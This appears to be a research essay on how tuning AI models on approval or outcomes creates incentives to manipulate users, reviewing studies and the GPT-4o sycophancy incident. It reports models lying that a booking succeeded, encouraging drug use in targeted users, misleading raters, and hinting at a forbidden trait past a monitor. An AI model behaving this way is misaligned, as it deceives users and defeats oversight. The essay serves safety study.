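The exaggerated forecast in the last row has the lowest loss, and it makes a run more likely than any of the accurate forecasts does. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never exactly self-confirming. A specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as the developer likes when there are two possible outcomes, but not when there are three or more.

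How the developer trains the forecaster makes a difference, though. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a risky applicant more interest, which makes a default more likely. They distinguish a stable model, which is the best one for the data its own use produces, from an optimal model, which has the lowest loss once its influence on the data counts too. In their simplest example, an event has probability ½ + μ if the forecast is 50%, and each extra point on the forecast adds ε points to the true probability. Under squared error, the two forecasts are

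$$\text{stable: } \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\mu}{1-\varepsilon}, \qquad \text{optimal: } \tfrac{1}{2} + \frac{\mu}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

With μ and ε both at 0.2, the stable forecast is 75%, which matches how often the event happens. The optimal forecast is 83%, but the event then happens 77% of the time. The optimal forecast is less honest and changes the event's probability more, but its expected error is lower (0.183 against 0.188).

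A developer can reach the stable forecast by repeatedly retraining on fresh data, each time treating the data as given. Perdomo and colleagues prove that this works if the model's influence is small enough and the loss is well behaved. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, extends the result to strong influence, provided that some part of the target doesn't depend on the model and the training is suitably regularised. So training a model on past outcomes is less dangerous than rewarding it for causing them.

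It still isn't safe, because the 99% forecast about the brother is stable and a model that starts near it may stay there. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, shows that accurate forecasts of social events are always achievable but often undesirable.

### Scoring answers that nobody reads

One way to remove the incentive is to score a forecast only when it can't have influenced anyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose this for an oracle, meaning an AI that does nothing except answer questions. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the oracle's answer from everybody, waits to see what happens and scores the answer automatically. The rest of the time people read the answer, and the oracle gets a reward of zero whatever follows. The reward is

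$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where $I_E$ is 1 if the system hid the answer and 0 otherwise, and *S* scores the answer *o* against the true value *F*. Manipulating a reader earns nothing, because no reader is present whenever there is a reward to earn. In the terms of *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019), no causal path runs from the world in which people read the answer to the reward.

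Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When the public saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company on course for a profit of 6 would make 7.8 if a forecast of 6 was published. The network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for published ones, because it had learned to predict what profits would be if nobody saw its forecasts.

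A warning should describe what will happen if nobody acts on it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want the prediction to prevent the harm it describes. For example, a bank regulator would want to know that a run is likely if nobody acts, so that it can step in.

The design works much less well for advice, because a forecast can be right even if nobody reads it, while advice such as "ask him what happened" can help the user only if he sees it. Armstrong and O'Rourke similarly note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment in cases where the answer stays hidden. So their oracle could estimate the chance of repayment, but nobody could tell from its score which of the four answers helps the user most.

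They also suggest restricting an oracle to a short list of safe answers and determining its reward after each answer. This prevents elaborate manipulation, but people read the answers, so a self-fulfilling answer can still earn the highest reward. They say the worst questions for such a system are those where naming an unlikely outcome is enough to make it likely.

### Incentives that stay hidden until the training changes

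Many systems could gain by influencing people but never learn to, because their training doesn't connect present actions with later rewards. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call such an incentive hidden and show that a system can start acting on it when engineers change the learning algorithm, even if the goal stays the same.

Their clearest test is a prisoner's dilemma that a program plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the present round's score by half a point and raises the next round's by one point. A program trained only to maximize its score in the present round should always defect, and the basic learners did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. With large populations, the learners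 often cooperated. Q-learning, a simple method, failed this test even without population-based training, cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

Cooperation is harmless here, but it shows that the learner has started acting to improve its own future inputs. Something equivalent happened in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training made predictions more accurate and also made users' interests drift faster and further. The simulation had some drift built in, so only the increase is informative.

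Krueger and colleagues tried rotating learners through copies of the environment, so that the benefits of each learner's influence went to the next one. This worked in the simple tests, with a few exceptions, but not in the recommender.

Something similar could happen at a chatbot company. Its engineers might train each model on single answers and then keep whichever version brings the most users back, so effects left out of the training would still influence which model they keep.

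### When the person doing the rating has changed

Advice can change the person who later judges it. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and would rate the first one −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one +100. After three items the total is +100, so a system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at the time will convert him.

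Asking Bob at the end makes matters worse. The converted Bob approves of everything, including the first item, so converting him becomes advantageous after a single step. This raises a concern about hindsight feedback from real users. A man who followed answer A may have spent a year telling his friends that his brother was using him. He might well report that the advice was excellent, and a reward based on his report would reinforce that advice.

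Using Bob's original preferences is also a problem, because people sometimes change their minds for good reasons. A therapy chatbot that served a user's initial views could entrench unhealthy ones. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. One of the strictest lets the system act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to inaction, so in Bob's case it does nothing, because his two selves never agree.

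The paper also shows that looking less far ahead is only a partial remedy. A short-sighted recommender chooses clickbait because it raises engagement now, whereas one that looked further ahead would avoid it because it erodes trust later. This is a real argument for counting later effects, although the paper is mostly about the dangers of doing so.

### Models that learned whom to manipulate

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models would find such strategies without being told to. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their scenarios. Other models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers trained the chatbot on this feedback, collected new conversations and repeated the process.

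- In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage harmful wishes, such as a return to drug use.
- When a booking tool failed, it told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it left out the drawbacks.
- On political questions, it agreed with extreme views.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Larger models behaved the same way, including the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2.

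At first every simulated user gave feedback that the model could exploit. The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having nearly all users reward sound advice. Even when only 2% of users rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful wishes, it learned to recognise those users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while advising everyone else properly. A model that tells the two groups apart earns more reward because it can please both.

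The obvious remedies had limited success. Adding safety data had little effect, even at 75% of the training mix. Filtering out conversations that another model judged harmful worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model switched from lying to subtler discouragement. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often did not change, and there was no difference in scores for the model that targeted 2% of users.

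All the users were simulated, and the researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. Most of the feedback was immediate, which limits what the study can show about later effects. A traveller who rated the false booking after reaching the airport, for example, would have rated it badly. The closest match to outcome training is the setting with undecided users, who acted on the advice and whose experience then affected their later ratings. There the model learned to promote harmful actions because the simulated users enjoyed them in the short run. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic, but it is a fairly direct example of a system changing what people do to improve its score.

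Evidence from a real product is milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for Meta's chatbot to attract "Love" reactions, a heart emoji that users can attach to a reply. About 0.1% of replies received one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, combined its scores with rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested two versions of the chatbot model on live users, with at least a million prompts for each.

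| Weight on Love | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to end conversations. It also became more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship.

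Saying goodbye too often is much less harmful than encouraging drug use. The training pressure was also modest, with a KL penalty and only four drafts per prompt. But averages over a million prompts would barely show behaviour aimed at a small group, so the experiment doesn't rule out the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Han and colleagues recommend using the Love score, alongside other checks, to decide which models to release. That would add the kind of outer selection loop that revealed hidden incentives in Krueger and colleagues' tests.

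### Rewarding one step at a time

A developer who accepts these arguments still wants a model that plans ahead. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to get the planning from a human or AI overseer. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for its own reward and for all the rewards that follow it. MONA trains each action *a* in situation *s* only on

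$$r^I(s, a) + r^A(s, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate, made without seeing the outcome, of how much the action helps later on. An action that secretly prepares a better score for step ten earns nothing extra at step one unless the overseer already considers it a good idea.

The researchers compared the two methods in three artificial environments, the first two with Gemini 1.5 Flash.

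In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. Under ordinary training, it wrote correct but trivial tests, which its poor programs passed. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

The model summarised a loan application, leaving out a personal characteristic it was supposed to ignore, and then decided from the summary alone. In the rigged data, the characteristic always predicted the "correct" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal the characteristic through the summary's tone, and a monitor failed to notice. With MONA, the characteristic had no effect on the decision.

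On a small grid, a program had to push one box into a hole. It could cheat by blocking a camera with one box and scoring twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original project's released data that ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time. Training with MONA led to no cheating and produced the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

The third result relied on perfect approval. Heath replaced it with a learned judge, which is closer to what a company would have. The best version still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. These pilot runs lasted at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the program probably just hadn't learned enough.

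Even when MONA works, it gives up good strategies that the overseer can't recognise, such as AlphaGo's move 37, which baffled expert Go players during the match. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems. It also doesn't prevent manipulation within a single step. If the overseer likes flattery, MONA will train the model to flatter, so it wouldn't stop a model from giving answer A to please the user. It would, however, remove the incentive to spend ten messages making the user dependent on the chatbot so that he rates the eleventh more highly.

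### What simulated outcomes leave open

Liang and colleagues' hindsight simulation removes the reward for making the user too optimistic. Farquhar and colleagues accept that this can address sycophancy but argue that feedback that does not depend on outcomes will be safer for future superhuman systems.

Their main evidence is a variation on the loan task. They passed each summary to a frozen copy of a decision-making model and judged the summary by scoring the resulting decision. The model in training couldn't coordinate with its future self, and MONA's short horizon was still in place, but the model learned to hint at the forbidden characteristic anyway because the frozen model responded to the hints. A simulated customer could play the same role as the frozen model, since the customer has to be able to act on what the chatbot wrote.

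At least three routes to manipulation therefore remain:

- The chatbot can steer the person towards choices that score well. If the score measures regret, an answer that stops the user from ever thinking about his brother again does nicely.
- It can change what the person values, as with Bob, if the changed person does the rating.
- It can exploit systematic mistakes in the simulator.

These routes matter little for a television purchase, but they matter a lot for an adviser that talks to the same person for months about his family. A developer can narrow the second route by setting the standard in advance, but this risks holding people to views they have outgrown.

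### Effects that nobody rewards

Later effects still happen when the reward leaves them out. Answer A can end a relationship whether or not anyone scores the result, and Liang and colleagues' shop assistant did the most damage when its training ignored what happened after the purchase. Krueger and colleagues concede that hiding an incentive doesn't prohibit the behaviour, which may still occur by accident.

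Training that rewards a later effect tends to get better at producing it as models improve. If the effect is left out of training, there is no such tendency, and any harm that results is accidental and not targeted at anyone. The comparison is therefore between harm from optimisation and harm from neglect, and for current chatbots the harm from neglect may well be larger.

The shop assistant example also complicates the argument, because a thumbs up is itself an effect on the reader. Anyone who objects to rewarding later effects on users should also object to training on their immediate ratings. On this view, the safest judge is someone the answer doesn't affect, such as a paid annotator. Williams and colleagues note that paid annotators are harder to exploit, since the model usually knows nothing about them individually and can't tailor its tactics to each one.

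A company can also measure effects without training on them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes experiments with people in the US, the UK and India on public policy, finance and health. The experiments measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics separately from how much it changes what people believe and do. Using such results to choose between models is still a weak form of selection, because picking the best of ten versions conveys at most 3.3 bits of information, while a training run can use feedback on millions of answers.

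A model can consider consequences without being rewarded for achieving them. Its written principles may ask it to consider how its advice will turn out, and an overseer can approve of answers that do so. The model gains nothing extra if the predicted result comes true, so it has no reason to force that result. However, Farquhar and colleagues warn that a model with an instilled "character" may pursue goals that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. Concern for the user doesn't guarantee good advice either. When models in a study by Williams and colleagues wrote out their reasoning, they almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

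For the man with the £500 loan, this approach would favour B if the overseer expects a conversation with his brother to go better than a break. Nobody would check that prediction against what happened, so the advice could be no better than the overseer's ability to predict the outcome.

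## Does approval of an answer predict how it turns out for the user?

The man who asked about his brother's £500 debt can rate an answer within seconds, but he may not know for months whether the advice was any good. If answers that people like on reading also tend to work out well, preference tuning already helps users, and developers can avoid the risks of training on later effects. But stronger tuning makes users worse off if the answers people like tend to work out badly.

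The tuning formula shows where the line falls. Let λ stand for 1/β, the strength of tuning, so that an answer's tuned probability π is proportional to its reference probability times $e^{\lambda r}$. As λ increases, the logarithm of each probability changes at the rate $r - \bar r$, where $\bar r$ is the current average rating. The average later value *u* therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\sum_y \pi(y)\,u(y) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-\bar r\big)\,u(y) = \operatorname{Cov}(r,u)$$

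This covariance is positive if answers with above-average ratings also tend to have above-average later value. More tuning helps users as long as the covariance stays positive across the answers the model currently gives.

With the invented scores for the four answers about the brother, the covariance between ratings and outcomes is −0.025 before tuning and −0.23 after tuning at β = 1. The tuned model chooses mainly between A ("he is using you") and B (ask him what happened), where ratings and outcomes disagree most. A developer who checked only the untuned model would have found almost no relationship, and so little reason to worry.

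### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case of approval misleading a company is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

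For example, suppose the main signal scores B one point above A, and each of three changes moves the total 0.4 points towards A. Any one change leaves B ahead by 0.6 points, so each looks fine when tested separately. All three together put A ahead by 0.2 points.

The checks before release mostly looked good too. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and the safety tests that could block a launch dealt mainly with malicious users. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction and released the update. It later described that decision as "the wrong call".

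The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is probably an improvement, but satisfaction still measures users' opinions of the answers rather than how the answers turned out for them.

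User complaints ended the update within days, but they came from people who recognised the flattery. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told it had potential. The article also reports that the version OpenAI restored was itself sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had complained about "the last couple of" updates, including the restored one, which had brought gains in maths, science and coding that the company didn't want to lose.

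A New York Times investigation found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. We can't tell from these cases how often a chatbot causes such a crisis. But an average rating is a poor way to detect these crises, because 50 people make no visible difference to an average across hundreds of millions.

### Picking a winner among whole models

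The test with a small group of users was an A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users different versions of a product and compares the results. OpenAI compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that, for the April update, engineers built many versions of GPT-4o and kept the handful with the best intelligence and safety scores. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and validated users too readily, but OpenAI went by the metrics and chose HH.

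An A/B test among several candidates is a form of best-of-*n*, with whole models in place of drafts. Suppose that approval and later value vary across candidate models according to a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Choosing the most popular of *n* models then changes the expected later value by

$$\rho \, m_n \ \text{standard deviations}$$

where $m_n$ is the average maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. For five candidates, $m_5$ is about 1.16. With ρ = 0.5, picking the winner improves later value by 0.58 standard deviations, while with ρ = −0.3 it lowers it by 0.35.

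Adding users to the test measures each model's popularity more precisely but does not help estimate ρ. An A/B test that counts thumbs ratings is also a weak check on a model trained on them, since such a model should do well on it. The testers who disliked HH were more useful because they applied a different standard.

Companies have commercial reasons to keep judging models by their popularity. HH had excelled at bringing users back, which OpenAI treats as a sign of usefulness. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and experts considered it safer. That October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo included a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

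Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day when OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on February 13, 2026, and that some protested, partly because they found its replacement cold. This is good evidence that these users wanted the model, but it doesn't establish whether using it did them good.

### Approval of conversations that could mislead

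In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a pattern similar to GPT-4o's in ordinary use of another company's model, Anthropic's Claude. Other models classified 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, so that the researchers didn't have to read them. The researchers looked for three risks: that a user would come to believe something false, would hand moral judgments to the AI, or would let it make personal decisions and write personal messages.

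Severe potential for distorting a user's view of reality appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and severe cases of the other two risks were rarer. But about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk, compared with less than 1% in software development. Distorted beliefs were most often about what another person thinks or feels, which is also the fault in answer A.

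The researchers also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. For all three risks, flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. But when the text suggested that users had already acted or judged against their own values, ratings were well below average, often because the users expressed regret. Ratings were still above average when users had apparently adopted a false belief. We would expect this pattern if people mark an answer down once they notice the harm, since someone who holds a false belief doesn't know that it is false.

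Companies rarely train on raw thumbs alone, so Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, another name for a reward model trained on preferences. It was the size of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The test went as follows:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,600 conversations that invited the AI to confirm a doubtful claim or take over a decision.
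2. Claude Haiku 4.5, with instructions that encouraged such behaviour, answered each one ten times, and the researchers kept the 360 prompts that most often drew a disempowering reply.
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 fresh answers to each of these prompts, and Opus 4.5 classified them.
4. The researchers applied best-of-*n* with the preference model and measured how often the winning answer was disempowering.

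The rate barely changed as *n* increased. The researchers compared the preference model with an artificial scorer that always chose an answer that wasn't disempowering whenever one was available. If half of all drafts were disempowering, this scorer would deliver a disempowering answer 6% of the time with four drafts, while a scorer with no preference would do so half the time. The real preference model behaved much more like the scorer with no preference. Anthropic's training had apparently removed the bias towards disempowering answers that raw thumbs ratings would suggest, without creating a bias against them.

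The study used deliberately unrepresentative prompts and a noisy grader. More fundamentally, it measures potential harm rather than outcomes. It counts a direct answer to a moral question as disempowering even if the answer is wise and the user is glad of it years later. It also treats each conversation separately, so it usually misses what happens to a user who acts on the advice and never mentions it again. Users rated whole conversations and had no alternative answer for comparison. The study therefore shows that users often approve of answers that look risky, but it doesn't show that those users fared worse.

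### When tuning makes raters less accurate

When a task has known answers, researchers can check whether the answers people approve of are correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues did this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two models of about 7 billion parameters. One model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program, and they earned bonuses for judging correctly. They saw outputs from before and after preference tuning without being told which kind they were judging.

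For the reading questions, the researchers tried one reward model trained on general chatbot preferences and another trained on judgments specific to this task. For programming, they saw that raters typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they set the reward to 1 for a program that passed the two easiest tests and 0 otherwise. Approval improved in all three cases, but accuracy barely changed.

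| | Change in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before → after | Change in wrong outputs approved (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | +23.5 |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | +24.1 |
| Programming | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | +18.3 |

In the second row, tuning left the raters less accurate than random guessing. The tuned models had learned to invent or cherry-pick evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the raters' own tests. Tuning on approval can therefore weaken the relationship between approval and quality, so a company can't measure that relationship once and assume it will hold.

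The conditions were unfavourable to raters. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, too long to read properly in three minutes, and the programming reward copied the raters' shortcuts. The models were also small and are now old, so the size of the effect may not carry over to current ones. The experiment is still useful as history because nobody instructed the models to mislead anyone. People rating advice are in a worse position than these raters were, because even with more time they couldn't find the outcome in the text.

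### What happens to users after weeks

Several randomised trials have since followed users of more recent systems. Their results are mixed, and most of the effects are small.

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships or, in the control group, about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it. The rate stayed above 60% even when the stakes were high. But the advice produced no more well-being than the chat about hobbies, and slightly less immediately after the conversation. Participants who followed the advice thought it had made them feel better, and those who followed suggestions about their hobbies thought so just as strongly.

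The study detected neither benefit nor harm. The researchers filtered out dangerous replies, though fewer than 1% of participants would have seen one without the filter. Participants also had only one conversation, so a real effect on well-being could easily have been too small to detect.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison between immediate approval and a later effect. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans either had no assigned AI or discussed personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. Those with the sycophantic version rated its conversations as more helpful, felt better after them and were more inclined to act on its advice, but over the same period they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives than the neutral group (5.51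 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

This divergence is in the direction that critics of immediate ratings predict, but it is modest. Satisfaction was an exploratory measure, and the groups didn't differ in time spent with others, intellectual humility or how well other people seemed to understand them. The researchers also chose situations in which the user was considering something unwise, where agreement is most likely to hurt.

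In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three styles without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, rather than that its advice was the most useful. A company using this comparison as an A/B test would have picked the version associated with lower social satisfaction.

Approval also changes with time. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of a Llama model to make it more or less eager to form a relationship with the user. In the first session, users rated the friendlier versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging. By the twentieth session, four weeks later, the gap was 4 points, so a developer who trained on first impressions would have overestimated the appeal of friendliness almost threefold.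 Users of the friendlier versions also became sadder about losing access to the model, and the month of conversations brought no measurable psychological or social benefit.

Using an AI assistant can affect people regardless of how good its answers are. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 625 regular ChatGPT users gave up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the shorter one, and two weeks after it ended the difference was 0.16. People who took the longer break also saw more people in person. Mood and working time did not change significantly.

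Most of these participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said that during the break they took questions to friends, relatives or colleagues instead. So someone who gets a good answer about his brother from a chatbot may miss a conversation with a friend, but that gives him no reason to rate the answer thumbs-down. The participants knew which group they were in, and about 30% didn't answer the final survey, so the lasting effect is less certain than the immediate one.

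Longer studies can't easily separate cause from effect. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a joint project of OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, measured loneliness, emotional dependence and compulsive use over a month. The heaviest users had the worst results, but OpenAI cautions that this is a correlation, and lonely people may use chatbots more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the companion service Character.AI about a year apart and found that sustained companionship use predicted lower well-being, through less contact with people. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants completed the second survey, and the study didn't assign anyone to use a companion.

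There are also positive results, mostly from products designed for a specific purpose. In the six-week trial described in *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), users of a well-being app called Flourish reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.23 standard deviations at week four and 0.33 at week six. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested a single session with a chatbot that helps people reconsider their beliefs about a breakup, and found a lasting reduction in distress. Immediate approval matched this outcome. Participants gave the session 7.9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it, compared with 5.8 for a control version without the chatbot.

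### Where ratings deserve trust

Ratings are still worth using despite these results. OpenAI considers its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. Users can tell at once if a program crashes or an answer ignores half the question, and most requests to chatbots are more like these cases than like a request for advice about a family quarrel. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection.

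People don't accept personal advice blindly either. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants were much less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, users found the friendlier versions more engaging but no more helpful, and their views on helpfulness stayed stable all month. A company may therefore learn more by asking users whether an answer helped than by asking whether they liked it. This is only a partial solution, because Ibrahim and colleagues' participants rated the sycophantic version as more helpful.

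Across the studies, ratings fairly consistently track quality when users can see an answer's faults before rating it, and become unreliable when the answer changes the beliefs or feelings on which the rating depends. Liang and colleagues' simulated shoppers were an extreme case because they rated answers before learning the truth. Approval is thus probably positively related to outcomes for most prompts and negatively for some. A single reward model trained on all of them will look good on average while rewarding bad advice on some prompts, such as those about a user's brother.

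People can change their opinions on reflection, even without new facts. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, analysed the chat histories of 52 volunteers and showed them how often they had asked an AI to judge or decide personal matters. The volunteers had underestimated how often they did this, and many were unhappy about it and intended to do it less. They had presumably found each request worthwhile when they made it.

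### A trial that would settle the question

Existing trials vary a model's style or whether people use one at all, but none varies when the ratings used to train it were given. A direct test would tune two versions of the same fine-tuned model, one on ratings users gave when they read the answers and the other on ratings the same kind of users gave three months later. The developer would randomly assign real users to either version or to the original model, then measure how they were doing after six months or a year. Liang and colleagues' shopping experiment had part of this design, but its participants learned the outcome within minutes.

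If users of the two tuned versions ended up equally well off, and better off than users of the original, immediate ratings would be good enough and collecting delayed ratings would waste money. If the version trained on immediate ratings left users worse off than the original, preference tuning would be harming them as the negative covariance predicts. Results should be reported separately for coding, factual questions and personal advice, because an average over all three could hide opposite effects.

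Advice can change the person who later judges it, so the trial should record opinions and also facts, such as whether the £500 came back and whether the brothers still speak. Neither version should be trained on these measures.

The trial would have to be large, but not impossibly so. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

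$$\frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

people. For an effect of 0.1, the size that Zhao and colleagues found for loneliness, this is 1,570. If only 37% of participants remained after a year, as in *Living with AI Companions*, each group would have to start with about 4,200.

A company with hundreds of millions of users could recruit that many quickly, and its A/B tests already assign people to models at random. Keeping the models unchanged for long enough would be harder. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after its launch, so results after six months would apply to a model that most users no longer had, although they would still show whether that model's ratings had predicted outcomes for users.

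## Can harm to other people be seen in a single response?

The trials of chatbots' later effects followed the users, not the brothers, partners or flatmates they had asked about. People outside the conversation can't rate the answer or take part in an A/B test, and they usually never learn that the conversation happened. Their interests can affect the answer only if a content rule protects them, or if a rater or the model considers them without being asked to. After sending the answer, the provider can still act on what it finds in its records.

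Whether checking a single response is enough depends on how much of the harm a careful reader could find in it. Companies largely test their models as if it were enough. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety evaluation measures whether a response makes harm more or less likely, and how severe the harm would be. The company summarizes this as the question "Given a specific input, did the model do the right thing?"

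The theoretical case for testing this way is decent. $w(x,y)$ is the average outcome for outsiders when a user asks *x* and receives *y*. This average depends only on the text, so a good enough forecaster could in principle estimate it by reading.

The argument depends on learning to forecast outcomes, which requires data that hardly anyone has collected so far. It also fails when the harm depends on other conversations, because the same answer to the same question can then be harmless in one case and damaging in another.

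### The brother's outcome

Suppose follow-up interviews had scored the brother's situation as well as the user's. His average score is −2 when the user received A ("he is using you"), because he often lost a relative who would have helped him. It is +1 when the user received B and asked him what had happened, and 0 when the user received C or D. These scores are invented, like the others in this example.

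| | Untuned | Tuned on ratings, β = 1 | Tuned on ratings, β = 0.5 | Tuned on the user's later value, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean outcome for the user | 0.10 | −0.04 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Mean outcome for the brother | −0.10 | −0.49 | −0.91 | 0.48 |

Tuning on ratings hurts the brother much more than the user, and it does so from the start. The covariance between ratings and outcomes gives the rate at which tuning changes the average outcome. Before any tuning, it is −0.025 for the user and

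$$\operatorname{Cov}(r,w) = -0.35 - (0.75)(-0.10) = -0.275$$

for the brother. The first small amount of tuning therefore costs him eleven times as much as it costs the user. A developer who followed up only with users would see a slight decline and might reasonably ignore it.

Hindsight feedback from the user raises the brother's mean to 0.48, but only because A is bad for both of them. Suppose instead that A usually works out well for the user. He stops lending money, saves far more than the £500 he lost and doesn't miss his brother, so his average is +2, while his brother's is still −2.

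| Reward used for tuning, β = 1 | Probability of A | Probability of B | User's mean | Brother's mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 | −0.10 |
| Raters' scores | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1.32 | −0.49 |
| User's later value | 0.53 | 0.29 | 1.35 | −0.77 |
| User's and brother's later values, added | 0.07 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

In this version, the user's hindsight is worse for the brother than the immediate ratings were. The measurement is accurate, since the user truthfully reports that the advice was excellent. Measuring his outcome better would only favour A more reliably.

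The brother does well only if his outcome counts in its own right. If it has weight κ, A scores 2 − 2κ and B scores 1 + κ, so B scores higher when κ is above one third. Data cannot determine κ, because it expresses how much an outsider's interests should count relative to those of the person who asked, who may also be paying for the service.

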